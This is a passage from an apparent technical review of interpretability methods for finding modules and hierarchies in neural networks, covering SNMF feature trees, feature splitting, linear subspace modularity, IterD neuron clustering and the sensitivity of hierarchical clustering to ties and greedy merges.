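| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

Each exclusive group raised its own day most and lowered the others, except that Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday and Saturday's also raised Sunday. This is the paper's best evidence for a hierarchy, because it comes from features at a single level and does not depend on building a tree. The evidence is also causal, and an arbitrary division would be unlikely to produce the opposite effects of the core and exclusive neurons.

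But it supports only two levels. Shafran and colleagues did not amplify the neurons that Saturday and Sunday share, so the counts are the only evidence for the weekend group. The published results also cover only the names of days. If the core raised "March" and "yesterday" just as much, it would represent time in general, and if it raised most nouns, it would hardly represent a concept. Amplifying neurons shows what they can do, but a lesion would be needed to test whether the model relies on them to write "Tuesday".

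### Factorising the features again

To build a tree, Shafran and colleagues apply SNMF to its own output. They factorise the feature matrix Z into a smaller set of broader features and a new matrix of amounts, then factorise the broader features in the same way. After several rounds, the approximation is

A ≈ Z₃Y₃Y₂Y₁Y₀

They used 400 features at the first level, then 200, 100 and 50, and then adjusted all the matrices together to reduce the remaining error. They linked each broad feature to the finer features that had the most of it and dropped links below a fixed threshold. This rule allows a fine feature to have two parents, so the result may not be a strict tree.

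In the three-neuron example, reducing the Python and JavaScript features to one gives their average, (1, 0.5, 0.5). The shared neuron keeps its full weight, while the neurons exclusive to one language lose half of theirs. Someone reading the tokens with the largest amounts of this feature would probably label it "programming".

Applied to GPT-2 Small with 200 sentences about time, the method joined single days into groups such as the weekend and the middle of the week, and then joined those into "day of week". Shafran and colleagues chose this subject partly because earlier work had found that GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle, with each day near the next. A circle is poorly suited to finding nested groups because it can be cut into equally good arcs in several ways, like the ring of 12 units that had a high modularity score wherever the boundaries fell. Saturday and Sunday share extra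 neurons, which is a reason to group them, but "middle of the week" might be a chance result of one run.

The other published trees come from 873 sentences on more varied subjects and include groups for dining and music. One tree joins features whose words are related by grammar rather than meaning, so the levels do not always run from narrow concepts to broad ones. All these examples come from the first MLP layer, and Shafran and colleagues say they chose them by hand from a larger pool.

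### Would any set of features form a tree?

Reducing 400 features to 50 means each broad feature must cover eight fine ones on average, whether or not the model has any broad concepts. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar effect in sparse autoencoders, called hedging. An autoencoder with too few features can reduce its error by combining features that tend to occur together.

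The labels make it harder to spot such combinations. To describe features, Shafran and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to find "the most obvious connection" between the tokens, without offering the option to answer that there is none. A language model can nearly always find something that a few words have in common. If the tree's node labels come from the same kind of prompt, a mixture of unrelated features will also get a sensible name.

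Shafran and colleagues ran one systematic test of the hierarchy. They factorised the activations for the 873 sentences into 500 features and then 200, and counted a fine feature as a child if it made up at least 2.5 per cent of the parent's total. Then they amplified each parent and child separately and recorded which words rose most. Coverage is the share of the children's top 10 words that are among the parent's top 50.

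| | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents with at least two children | 93 | 67 |
| Coverage, actual children | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Coverage, random features | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Difference between siblings' top words | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Difference between random features' top words | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random control is too easy to beat to support their conclusion that the hierarchies belong to the model and are not artefacts of SNMF. If each fine feature has one parent, the factorisation makes the parent a weighted sum of its children, much as Watanabe's parent clusters were averages of their parts. If the factorisation put a feature for tyres and a feature for Tuesdays under the same parent, amplifying the parent would promote both sets of words, and coverage would be high even though the two features are unrelated. A fairer control would measure the coverage of artificial parents made by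 adding up randomly chosen fine features.

In the last two rows of the table, siblings shared almost no top words, and hardly more than random features did. Shafran and colleagues take this to mean that the children specialise. This is possible, since "tyre" and "engine" both belong under "car" without promoting the same words, but the low overlap gives some reason to worry because unrelated features would produce the same numbers.

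They could also have scored the tree against ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts, which they used only to generate the 873 sentences. ConceptNet records, for example, that a tyre is part of a car, so the score would have shown whether features for parts of a car end up under the same parent more often than expected by chance.

### Other random starts

Shafran and colleagues say that they did not rigorously compare ways of initialising the factorisation, and acknowledge that different initialisations may lead to different solutions. They do not report building a second tree from a new initialisation, or a tree from a model with random weights.

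Work on a related method suggests that the random initialization could matter a lot. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time. The transcoders in each pair were trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 and differed only in their random initialization. They had 9,800 features in common when each had about 32,000, but only 22,000 in common when each had a million.

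Of the 9,800 recurring features, 7,600 closely matched a single neuron. The features that combined neurons in other ways varied much more between runs, which is worrying for SNMF because its features are combinations by design. But transcoders are far larger and learn from different data with a different objective, so this is a reason to repeat the SNMF analysis rather than evidence that SNMF's trees are unstable.

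Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case where groups of neurons represented a concept better than single neurons did. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each were active, and no neuron represented only red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did represent red cleanly.

### Splitting features instead of merging them

Researchers have found similar families of features with sparse autoencoders, where one feature in a small autoencoder can split into several in a larger one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders of different sizes on one small language model. With 512 features, a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. They called this feature splitting.

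One of the three features responded mainly to letters in base64 and another to digits. Bricken and colleagues could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found that they contained ordinary text. They had not expected the model to make that distinction, so splitting can reveal something new about a model. But the links between sizes did not form a tree, because features at one size could both split and merge to form the features at the next.

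Splitting often produces finer versions of existing features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when an autoencoder doubles in size, only a third of the larger one's features represent new concepts. The paper also describes absorption, in which a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. A general punctuation feature might then miss commas, making the general concept look narrower than it is.

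Shafran and colleagues describe their merging as the inverse of feature splitting. They think splitting reflects how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons and need not be a by-product of training autoencoders. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that it can be one. A standard autoencoder minimises its reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of its features. Suppose the activations for "JavaScript" are the sum of a general programming direction and a JavaScript direction at right angles to it, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features have a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions needs only √2, about 1.41, so its penalty is smaller.

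The autoencoder would therefore tend to learn separate JavaScript and Python features even if the model had a distinct direction for programming. Dorrell proves more generally that, in the best solution, no feature is active only when another feature is active, which rules out a "digits in base64" feature nested inside a "base64" feature. So splitting is poor evidence about whether the model has a hierarchy. The proof does not directly apply to SNMF, which limits the number of neurons in a feature instead of penalising total activation, and it does not affect the weekday interventions.

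How broad features are may depend on the model as well as on the number of features. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama and Gemma into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, and used a language model to label a sample of the regions as broad themes or narrow word patterns. The share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions in both models, but it grew much more in Gemma, and most of Llama's regions were still broad at 32,000. Since the procedure was the same, the difference probably comes from the models.

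## When modules are directions in activation space instead of sets of neurons

Overlapping groups let one neuron have several roles, but each group is still a list of neurons. Saha and colleagues replace the lists with directions in activation space.

### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network performs two functions. Function A uses a number a, and function B uses b. Neuron 1 has the activation a + b, and neuron 2 has a − b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. The next layer recovers a as the average of the two activations and b as half their difference.

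Switching off either neuron damages both functions. With neuron 1 off, the activations are 0 and 2, from which the next layer computes a = 1 and b = −1. With neuron 2 off, the activations are 4 and 0, and the next layer computes a = 2 and b = 2.

Subtracting the average from both activations instead leaves 1 and −1. The next layer then receives a = 0 and b = 1, so function A loses its input and function B is unaffected. Setting both activations to their average, 3, removes function B's input and leaves function A unaffected. This is a double dissociation between directions rather than neurons, since changing a moves the activations along (1, 1) and changing b moves them along (1, −1).

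These two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each function its own axis. Rotation can't do this when the directions aren't at right angles. For example, if neuron 1 has the activation a + b and neuron 2 has the activation b, the directions for a and b are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. A linear map can still separate the functions, because b is neuron 2's activation and a is neuron 1's activation minus neuron 2's.

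### Three definitions of modularity

Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity by the change of coordinates that it takes to separate two functions:

- A network has unit-level modularity if reordering the neurons is enough, so that each function has neurons of its own.
- It has orthogonal modularity if a rotation is enough, as in the first example.
- It has linear modularity if an invertible linear map is enough. Such a map can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it.

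At each level, they divide the new coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else.

Saha and colleagues call this a hierarchy because the definitions are nested. Reordering is a special case of rotation (if reflections are allowed), and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map. The hierarchy is not a tree of modules, since each analysis produces two modules side by side, with no smaller modules inside them. They leave divisions into more than two functions to future work.

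The linear map also has a limit on its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its least. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and the map in the second example has a condition number of about 2.6. If the two directions were (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the number would be about 200, and separating the functions would mean magnifying the tiny difference between the directions. In practice the limit was loose, since some maps for an image model had condition numbers of around 10,000.

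The maps must be limited in flexibility. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for finding the indirect object of a sentence, a task those models cannot do. Linear maps are far more restricted, but a similar trade-off applies on a smaller scale. As the permitted maps become more flexible, successfully separating two functions becomes weaker evidence for modules, while failing to separate them becomes stronger evidence against modules.

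### Learning a map and removing a block

The researchers specify the two functions in advance and train the map to find them. Their main tests use recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step. In these tests, they train a linear readout on each block. The readout for block A must solve task A using only that block, and likewise for B. This rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task, but doesn't penalise block A for also containing information about task B.

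To test the result, they apply the map at every time step, set one block to zero, map the activations back and let the network continue. They then measure accuracy on new trials of both tasks and calculate a double dissociation index:

index = max(0, min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂))

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 after removing each task's own block, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops after removing the other task's block. The index is positive only if the smaller of S₁ and S₂ exceeds the larger of C₁ and C₂.

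In one example, each of ten small 256-unit networks receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that specifies which of the two to judge.

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The average intended effects are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the average side effects are 2.6 and 3.6 points, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The index cannot reach 1 here because guessing is right half the time. Reducing one task at a time to guesswork could give an index of at most about 0.37.

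This separation appeared only with the linear map. Assigning neurons to tasks and rotating the space both gave an index close to zero at every block size. The networks are not fully divided, because removing the residual harms both tasks about equally.

Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. These directions accounted for about 77 and 76 per cent of the variation, respectively, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As with the units in Watanabe's tree, a direction's correlation with the evidence is not evidence that the network uses that direction.

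### Eleven tasks in one network

The most important results come from recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks taken from animal experiments. Saha and colleagues focus on two that share no computation. One requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

They trained networks with two activation functions. Softplus gives only positive activations, while tanh gives activations between −1 and 1. Earlier work had found that networks of this kind form clusters of specialised units with softplus but not with tanh. To measure specialisation, Saha and colleagues compare how much a unit's activation varies during each task:

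(variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

A unit with a variance of 0.9 in one task and 0.1 in the other scores 0.8 or −0.8. A unit counts as specialised if its score is above 0.5 or below −0.5. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of the units met this criterion, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks.

The double dissociation index shows how much of the separation each level reveals:

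| Activation function | Units sorted by the variance score | Best reordering found | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | – | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

After a rotation, removing each of the two blocks in the tanh networks mostly harms a different task. Someone who analyzed only single units would conclude that these networks have no modules for the tasks.

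The linear map scores slightly lower than the rotation in softplus networks, although every rotation is also a permitted linear map. The difference must come from the training or the test trials, so gaps of 0.03 between levels mean little. The best reordering found may not be the best possible, because there are far too many ways to assign 256 units to three blocks for the search to try them all.

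Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) had predicted this result in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained recurrent networks on 15 similar tasks, recorded how much each unit varied during each phase of each task, and applied hierarchical clustering to these profiles. In softplus networks, this produced clusters of units that served particular computations. For example, removing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. In tanh networks, units did not fall into such clusters, but the same phases of different tasks still resembled each other. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that the clusters were present but "not aligned to unit axes".

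Driscoll and colleagues' explanation is that computations which might interfere with each other need to occupy directions at right angles. If activations cannot be negative, two activity patterns can be at right angles only if no neuron is active in both, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each pattern uses its own neuron. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, but the second needs a negative activation, which tanh allows and softplus does not. They add that a training penalty on high activity also favours directions aligned with individual neurons.

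However, tanh and softplus networks may differ in more than the rotation of their modules. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* compares recurrent networks with different activation functions on the same tasks, and reports that activity in tanh networks follows different paths from activity in networks with two other functions. Tanh and softplus networks may therefore solve a task differently, which could be why even the linear map separates the tasks less well in tanh networks.

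### Could the training create the separation?

A method that trains a map to separate two named functions might succeed with any two functions. Saha and colleagues therefore tried the method on two other pairs, this time of tasks that share computations. The table gives the highest index from any setting of the linear map.

| Pair of tasks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in the opposite direction; report the stronger stimulus | 0.70 | 0.47 |
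| Report the stronger stimulus; do the same with a delay between stimuli | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Report the stronger stimulus; do the same while ignoring other stimuli | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The method failed where it should have, which is good evidence that it doesn't separate everything. But only three of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 tasks were tested, and only one of those three had no computation in common. Testing the other 52 would show whether the index rises steadily as tasks share less computation.

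They ran two further controls on the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they generated 100 random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers, and these averaged 0.010. No control map had an index as high as that of the learned map for the same network.

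The random maps help to answer an old objection from psychology. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which lesions still produced apparent double dissociations. It attributes them to the tails of a bell curve, because with enough lesions, a few will happen to harm one task much more than the other. If this explained the results here, some of the 1,000 random maps should have come close to the learned ones.

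Another objection is that a double dissociation doesn't have to reflect separate modules, even when it isn't due to chance. *Commentary on Thomas* discusses a network that David Plaut trained to map the spellings of words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they relied more on the network's recurrent connections and less on its feedforward ones. Damaging the feedforward connections was worse for abstract words, and damaging the recurrent ones was worse for concrete words, although neither set of connections was a module for one kind of word.

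The index does not rule out such cases. If one lesion lowers accuracy by 40 points on abstract words and 20 on concrete words, and another does the reverse, the index is 0.2. The size of the side effects is therefore as informative as the index. In the motion and colour networks, the side effects were below 4 points, which is hard to explain if both functions rely heavily on the same two parts.

Training a subspace also creates a problem that switching off whole neurons does not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses directions that combine a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally never varies. Suppose coordinate x carries the answer to task A but is disconnected, while coordinate y is dormant and always 0. A readout can get the answer from a direction halfway between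 x and y. When x is 2, removing that direction changes the coordinates from (2, 0) to (1, −1). This gives y a value it never normally has, which may change the output. If x is 0 throughout task B, removing the direction does not affect task B.

Such a lesion would seem to remove a module for task A even though the network uses neither coordinate for that task. Random maps and shuffled answers don't rule this out, because they would rarely find the direction. One could check whether the activations after a lesion stay within their normal range.

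The way researchers choose a subspace can also exaggerate its effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied copying part of a language model's activations from one input to another. Copying only a trained subspace often changed the output more than copying all the activations did. This can happen when the rest of the activations have the opposite effect. If copying everything changes the output by 10, the subspace might contribute 14 and the rest −4. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, from rewarding ever larger effects to matching the network's own effect.

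Every 100 rounds of training, Saha and colleagues estimated how much accuracy would fall after removing each block, and they kept the version of the map with the largest falls. The training itself didn't reward large effects, but this selection may raise the index somewhat for trained maps compared with simply sorting the units. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the same selection could not separate tasks that share a computation.

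### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues used pairs of examples instead of tasks. They redrew each photograph in the styles of many paintings. Training aimed to place pictures of the same scene close together in the content block, and pictures in the same style close together in the style block. For language, it aimed to place paraphrases close together in one block, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words close together in the other.

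In these tests, the researchers take a new picture or sentence, find its nearest neighbours in each block, and count how many have the relevant property. They don't lesion the network. For pictures, they divide the fraction of neighbours with the right style in the style block by the same fraction in the content block, and do the reverse for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The language score is 0 if the right sentences appear among the neighbours equally often in both blocks, and 1 if they appear only in the intended block.

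| Model and property | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (images), style ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base, content ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (language), syntax score | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL, meaning score | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Most other image models gave similar results, but the ResNet family's ratios stayed close to 1 even with the linear map. Some of what counts as syntax in the language tests may be something simpler, because the published examples of sentences with the same structure share small words such as "through" and "when", which a block could track without representing grammar.

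Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information can be read from different subspaces, but not that the network uses them separately. The separation might even come from the pictures. Average colour differs between painting styles, so a block that recorded only average colour could be used to find pictures in the same style, and average colour can be computed from the raw pixels without any network.

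The controls for image models do not settle this. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels, the ratios fell to about 1, but shuffled labels do not correspond to anything in the pictures. They also tried to separate the exact content of digit pictures from the digit shown and, as they expected, failed. No map could have succeeded, because any block that identifies the exact picture also identifies its digit. A more useful control would apply the method to an untrained network, or to two properties that vary independently but that we have no reason to expect the network to process separately, such as the brightness of a picture's left and right halves.

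Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the natural next step is to remove the content block and test whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

### Finding subspaces without naming them first

Like the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, these maps can only find functions that someone has already named. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) avoids naming functions in advance. Its method rotates a language model's activations and divides the new coordinates into small blocks. Training adjusts the rotation so that each activation has a close neighbour within each block. The idea is that a block for a single variable, such as the previous word, holds only one value at a time, so its activations should lie along relatively few lines. If two blocks still share too much information, the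 method merges them and continues training.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information that earlier work had located in the model. For each, they replaced one block at a time with its value from a different input and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks. The score is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has nearly all of it. The learned rotation averaged 0.71, while the original coordinates and a random rotation both averaged 0.21.

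That comparison suggests that the original coordinates have no special significance, but it covers the coordinates of the running total that each layer adds to, not the neurons inside an MLP layer. Huang and Hahn also chose the training settings that scored best on these five tests, which may have inflated the learned rotation's scores.

In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers set up conflicts between what the model had learned and what the prompt said, for example by falsely stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Replacing one block stopped the model from using its stored knowledge without affecting its use of the prompt, and replacing another did the reverse. This double dissociation is stronger evidence than the retrieval tests, because the researchers intervened in the model and had not trained the blocks to separate these two functions.

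### What this means for clustering neurons

Several methods for clustering neurons would fail on the original two-neuron example. The weights from a and b to the neurons are 1 or −1, and the weights to the next layer are ½ or −½, so a weight graph that ignores signs, like that of Filan and colleagues, gives both functions identical connections to both neurons. If a and b are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the two activations is zero, and so is the output sensitivity of Lange and colleagues. A clustering method based on either measure would treat the neurons as unrelated and might put them in separate clusters, each of which serves both functions.

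Merging has a similar limitation. If neuron 3's activation always equals the sum of the activations of neurons 1 and 2, the layer contains a redundant neuron. But no two of the three may be alike, in which case Iterative Feature Merging would not merge any of them.

Finding no clusters of neurons therefore does not show that a network has no modules. A low modularity score, a weight graph no more clusterable than its shuffled copies, and lesions of neuron clusters that harm every function equally are evidence only against unit-level modularity. Even a failed search for linear subspaces leaves some doubt, because the training may have missed the right map or the network may encode the functions non-linearly.

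Positive results for clusters of neurons are still informative. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are not arbitrary axes. In softplus networks, sorting neurons by task recovered most of the separation that a rotation achieved.

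## Moving one neuron at a time: how the order of steps can change the result

Neurons are not arbitrary axes, so it still makes sense to sort them into groups. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided all the MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, into between 5 and 20 modules. Each neuron belongs to exactly one module, which can include neurons from any layer. They report that the modules show a "function hierarchy". However, their algorithm moves one neuron at a time and each move affects the next, so some of the result may come from the order of the moves.

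### Sorting half a million neurons

Yu and colleagues ran the models on 8,400 texts from a public collection of instructions, with 1,200 in each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They used 7,000 texts to find the modules and kept the other 1,400 for testing. For each neuron and text, they averaged the size of the neuron's activation over the tokens. They rescaled these averages so that each neuron's values had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the texts. A high value means that the text activates the neuron more strongly than usual.

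A module pairs a set of neurons with a set of texts. The algorithm doesn't know the categories, and looks for the K modules with the highest value of

L = ξ × B

Here ξ is the average rescaled activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. B is a balance score:

B = K / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_K)

where n is a module's number of neurons multiplied by its number of texts. One tiny module is enough to make B very low. Without this score, the search could end with one huge module and many tiny ones.

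The algorithm, Iterative Decoupling (IterD), starts from a random partition or one made by a standard method such as k-means. It goes through the neurons and moves each one to the module that gives the highest L, with the texts held fixed. Then it does the same for the texts, with the neurons held fixed. It repeats both steps until nothing moves.

The balance score, B, strongly favours modules of equal size. With N neurons, M texts and K modules, B cannot exceed NM/K², and it reaches this limit only if all modules have the same number of neurons and the same number of texts. The largest model has 28 layers of 18,944 MLP neurons, or 530,432 neurons. For five modules and 7,000 texts, the limit is about 148.5 million, and IterD reached 145.2 million. The same calculation for the other models and numbers of modules gives about 95 per cent of the limit or more, so the modules are always nearly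 equal in size. There is no obvious reason why coding and translation should need the same number of neurons, so the module sizes probably reflect the objective more than the structure of Qwen.

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five other clustering methods. To test whether the modules carry useful information, they averaged each module's activation on each text and trained a linear classifier to predict the text's category from these K averages. The table gives accuracy on the 1,400 test texts for the largest model and one of the two classifiers they tried.

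| Method | L, 5 modules (millions) | L, 20 modules (millions) | Accuracy, 5 modules | Accuracy, 20 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 29.6 | 0.4 | 51.2% | 79.3% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 32.8 | 0.6 | 52.5% | 79.9% |
| Agglomerative | 15.0 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Spectral | 1.0 | 0.0 | 35.4% | 77.3% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 43.9 | 4.3 | 49.1% | 77.8% |
| IterD | 64.6 | 9.0 | 60.0% | 81.8% |

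IterD had the highest L for every model and number of modules, as expected, because no other method tries to maximise L. Accuracy is better evidence. IterD was the most accurate in all 24 comparisons, but its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.2 percentage points (about three texts) to 7.5. With 20 modules, even the worst method in the table reached 77 per cent, which means that much of the accuracy doesn't depend on finding the right modules. Random modules of equal size would have been a useful control.

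Yu and colleagues did not switch off any modules, so these results don't show that the models rely on them.

### A hierarchy inferred from separate runs

The evidence for a hierarchy comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, which Yu and colleagues divided into 10, 15 and 20 modules. They used another language model to identify what the texts that most activated each module had in common, and named the modules after the answers. The division into 10 has one module for "Algorithmic Programming" and one for "Writing". The division into 20 has separate modules for code analysis and debugging and for software and system programming, and three for creative, formal and professional writing.

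IterD ran separately for each number of modules, and it doesn't force the 20 modules to fit inside the 10. This is an advantage over a merge tree, in which small clusters always fit inside larger ones. So if nearly all the neurons for creative writing came from the earlier writing module, that would be a real discovery.

But Yu and colleagues compared only the modules' names and their positions on a two-dimensional map, and did not report how many neurons the modules share. With ten modules of equal size, about 10 per cent of a new module's neurons would come from "Writing" by chance, and all of them would if the new module were nested perfectly inside it. The published names are compatible with any figure in between.

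The names would probably become narrower even without nesting. The balance score keeps the modules nearly equal in size, so doubling their number halves the number of texts in each, and a smaller set of texts usually has a more specific description. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at all three settings. This is some evidence that the method finds similar things each time, but modules with these names were likely anyway, because coding, mathematics and writing each made up a seventh of the texts.

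### Which neuron moves first

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that each neuron's new module depends on the neurons IterD has already moved in the same pass. They do not report shuffling the order of the neurons or comparing different starting partitions.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten writing texts, ten coding texts and four neurons. Neurons 1 to 4 have average rescaled activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and −0.8 on the writing texts, and the same values with the signs reversed on the coding texts. IterD starts with neurons 1, 2 and 3 in the writing module and neuron 4 in the coding module.

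| Neurons moved to the coding module | ξ | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 15 | 7.1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.425 | 20 | 8.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.375 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 0.325 | 15 | 4.9 |

If IterD visits neuron 1 first, it moves that neuron to improve the balance and leaves neuron 2 where it is, which gives a final L of 8.5. If it visits neuron 2 first, it moves neuron 2 instead and stops at 7.5, because moving neuron 1 as well would lower L to 4.9 and moving neuron 2 back would lower it to 7.1. Exchanging the two neurons would raise L to 8.5, but IterD never moves two neurons at once.

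This example has no ties. The order matters because both neurons compete for one place, and the first one visited takes it. In a real model, neurons with no strong preference for a module are the most likely to end up in different modules when the order changes. This might change thousands of memberships without changing a module's main function. It could also have larger effects, because the neurons determine where the texts go, and the texts then affect every neuron in the next pass. Only repeated runs with different orders could show how large the effect is.

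### Ties in a merge tree

Agglomerative clustering doesn't visit units in turn, so their order matters only if there is a tie. Suppose units 1 to 4 lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3.1. Unit 2 is at distance 1 from both unit 1 and unit 3. Under average linkage, the choice of which one to merge with unit 2 first determines the rest of the tree.

| First merge | Second merge | Final merge | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
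| Units 1 and 2, at 1 | Units 3 and 4, at 1.1 | At 2.05 | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| Units 2 and 3, at 1 | Unit 1 joins them, at 1.5 | At 2.1 | {1, 2, 3} and {4} |

Software often breaks the tie by the order in which the units are listed. That order is arbitrary in a neural network, since shuffling a layer's units along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes.

*Solving Non-uniqueness in Agglomerative Hierarchical Clustering Using Multidendrograms* (Fernández and Gómez, 2008) points out that a tie causes ambiguity only if it is for the shortest distance and the tied pairs share a cluster. If A and B are as close as C and D, both pairs will merge whichever goes first. Ties can also arise partway through. Suppose four units lie at 0, 2, 4 and 7, so that unit 2 is equally close to units 1 and 3. Under average linkage, joining units 1 and 2 creates another tie, because unit 3 is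 then at distance 3 from both the new cluster and unit 4. Average linkage can therefore produce three different trees.

The number of possible trees can be very large. In *mdendro*, Fernández and Gómez (2023) cluster 51 grapevine varieties compared by a few genetic markers. The 1,275 distances between the varieties have only 11 different values, so average linkage can produce 11,160 structurally different trees. In another example, complete linkage on 23 soils has a single ambiguous tie. One way of breaking it produces a tree in which the five soils a surveyor had classed as brown earths don't all come together until they have merged with soils from five other groups.

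Many common programs, including the standard functions in R and MATLAB, ignore the problem. Others only warn the user. *MultiDendrograms* (2012) quotes Mathematica's warning: "Ties have been detected; reordering input may produce a different result."

Ties are most likely when the units' descriptions can take only a few values. Patil and colleagues described each unit by a list of ones and zeros marking which later units it can reach, so many of the distances between units must be equal. Exact ties are unlikely among Watanabe's correlations, although the random order of sign flips might still affect the digit tree.

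One solution is to merge all the tied clusters at once, so that the result is the same for any order of the units. *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) defines the standard linkage rules this way, after showing that five points can produce three different trees under complete linkage. Fernández and Gómez use a similar method that also records the range of distances within each merged group. In the example with units at 0, 1, 2 and 3.1, the first three units would merge in a single step with a range from 1 to 2, and the fourth would join last.

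### A tiny change in a distance

A unique tree can still be sensitive to a small change in one unit. If unit 3 moves from 2 to 2.001, the tie disappears and average linkage gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If it moves to 1.999, the result is {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Neither version has a tie, so the order of the units makes no difference, but a change of 0.002 in one unit produces a different hierarchy.

Carlsson and Mémoli show that average and complete linkage can both jump in this way, even when they merge all tied pairs at once. For three points in a line with gaps of 1 and 1, complete linkage with simultaneous merging joins all three at height 1. If the second gap grows by any amount, the third point joins at a height of more than 2.

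Single linkage does not have this problem. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that if no distance between two points changes by more than some amount, the height at which any two points first join changes by no more than that amount. But single linkage ignores how compact a group is. It gives the same tree for a long chain of evenly spaced points as for a set of points that are all equally far from each other, which is one reason many practitioners prefer the less stable rules.

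Fernández and Gómez recommend treating two distances as equal if they differ by less than the precision of the measurements. For neurons, a researcher could estimate this precision by calculating the same distance on different sets of inputs. If the distance between two units varies by 0.05 from one set to the next, a difference of 0.001 between two distances is too small to justify merging one pair before another, but the software will still merge the closer pair first.

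### Early merges that cannot be undone

Greedy merging can also give a poor result without ties, because it never separates units once it has joined them. Suppose four units lie at 0, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.3. Ward's method joins units 2 and 3 first, since they are closest, and then adds unit 1. The resulting clusters, {1, 2, 3} and {4}, have a within-cluster sum of squares of 2.21.

The partition {1, 2} and {3, 4} has a sum of only 1.33, which is much better by Ward's criterion, but the first merge has already ruled it out. To reach it, the method would have had to start with a merge that raised the sum by 0.61 instead of 0.50. Listing the units in a different order would not help.

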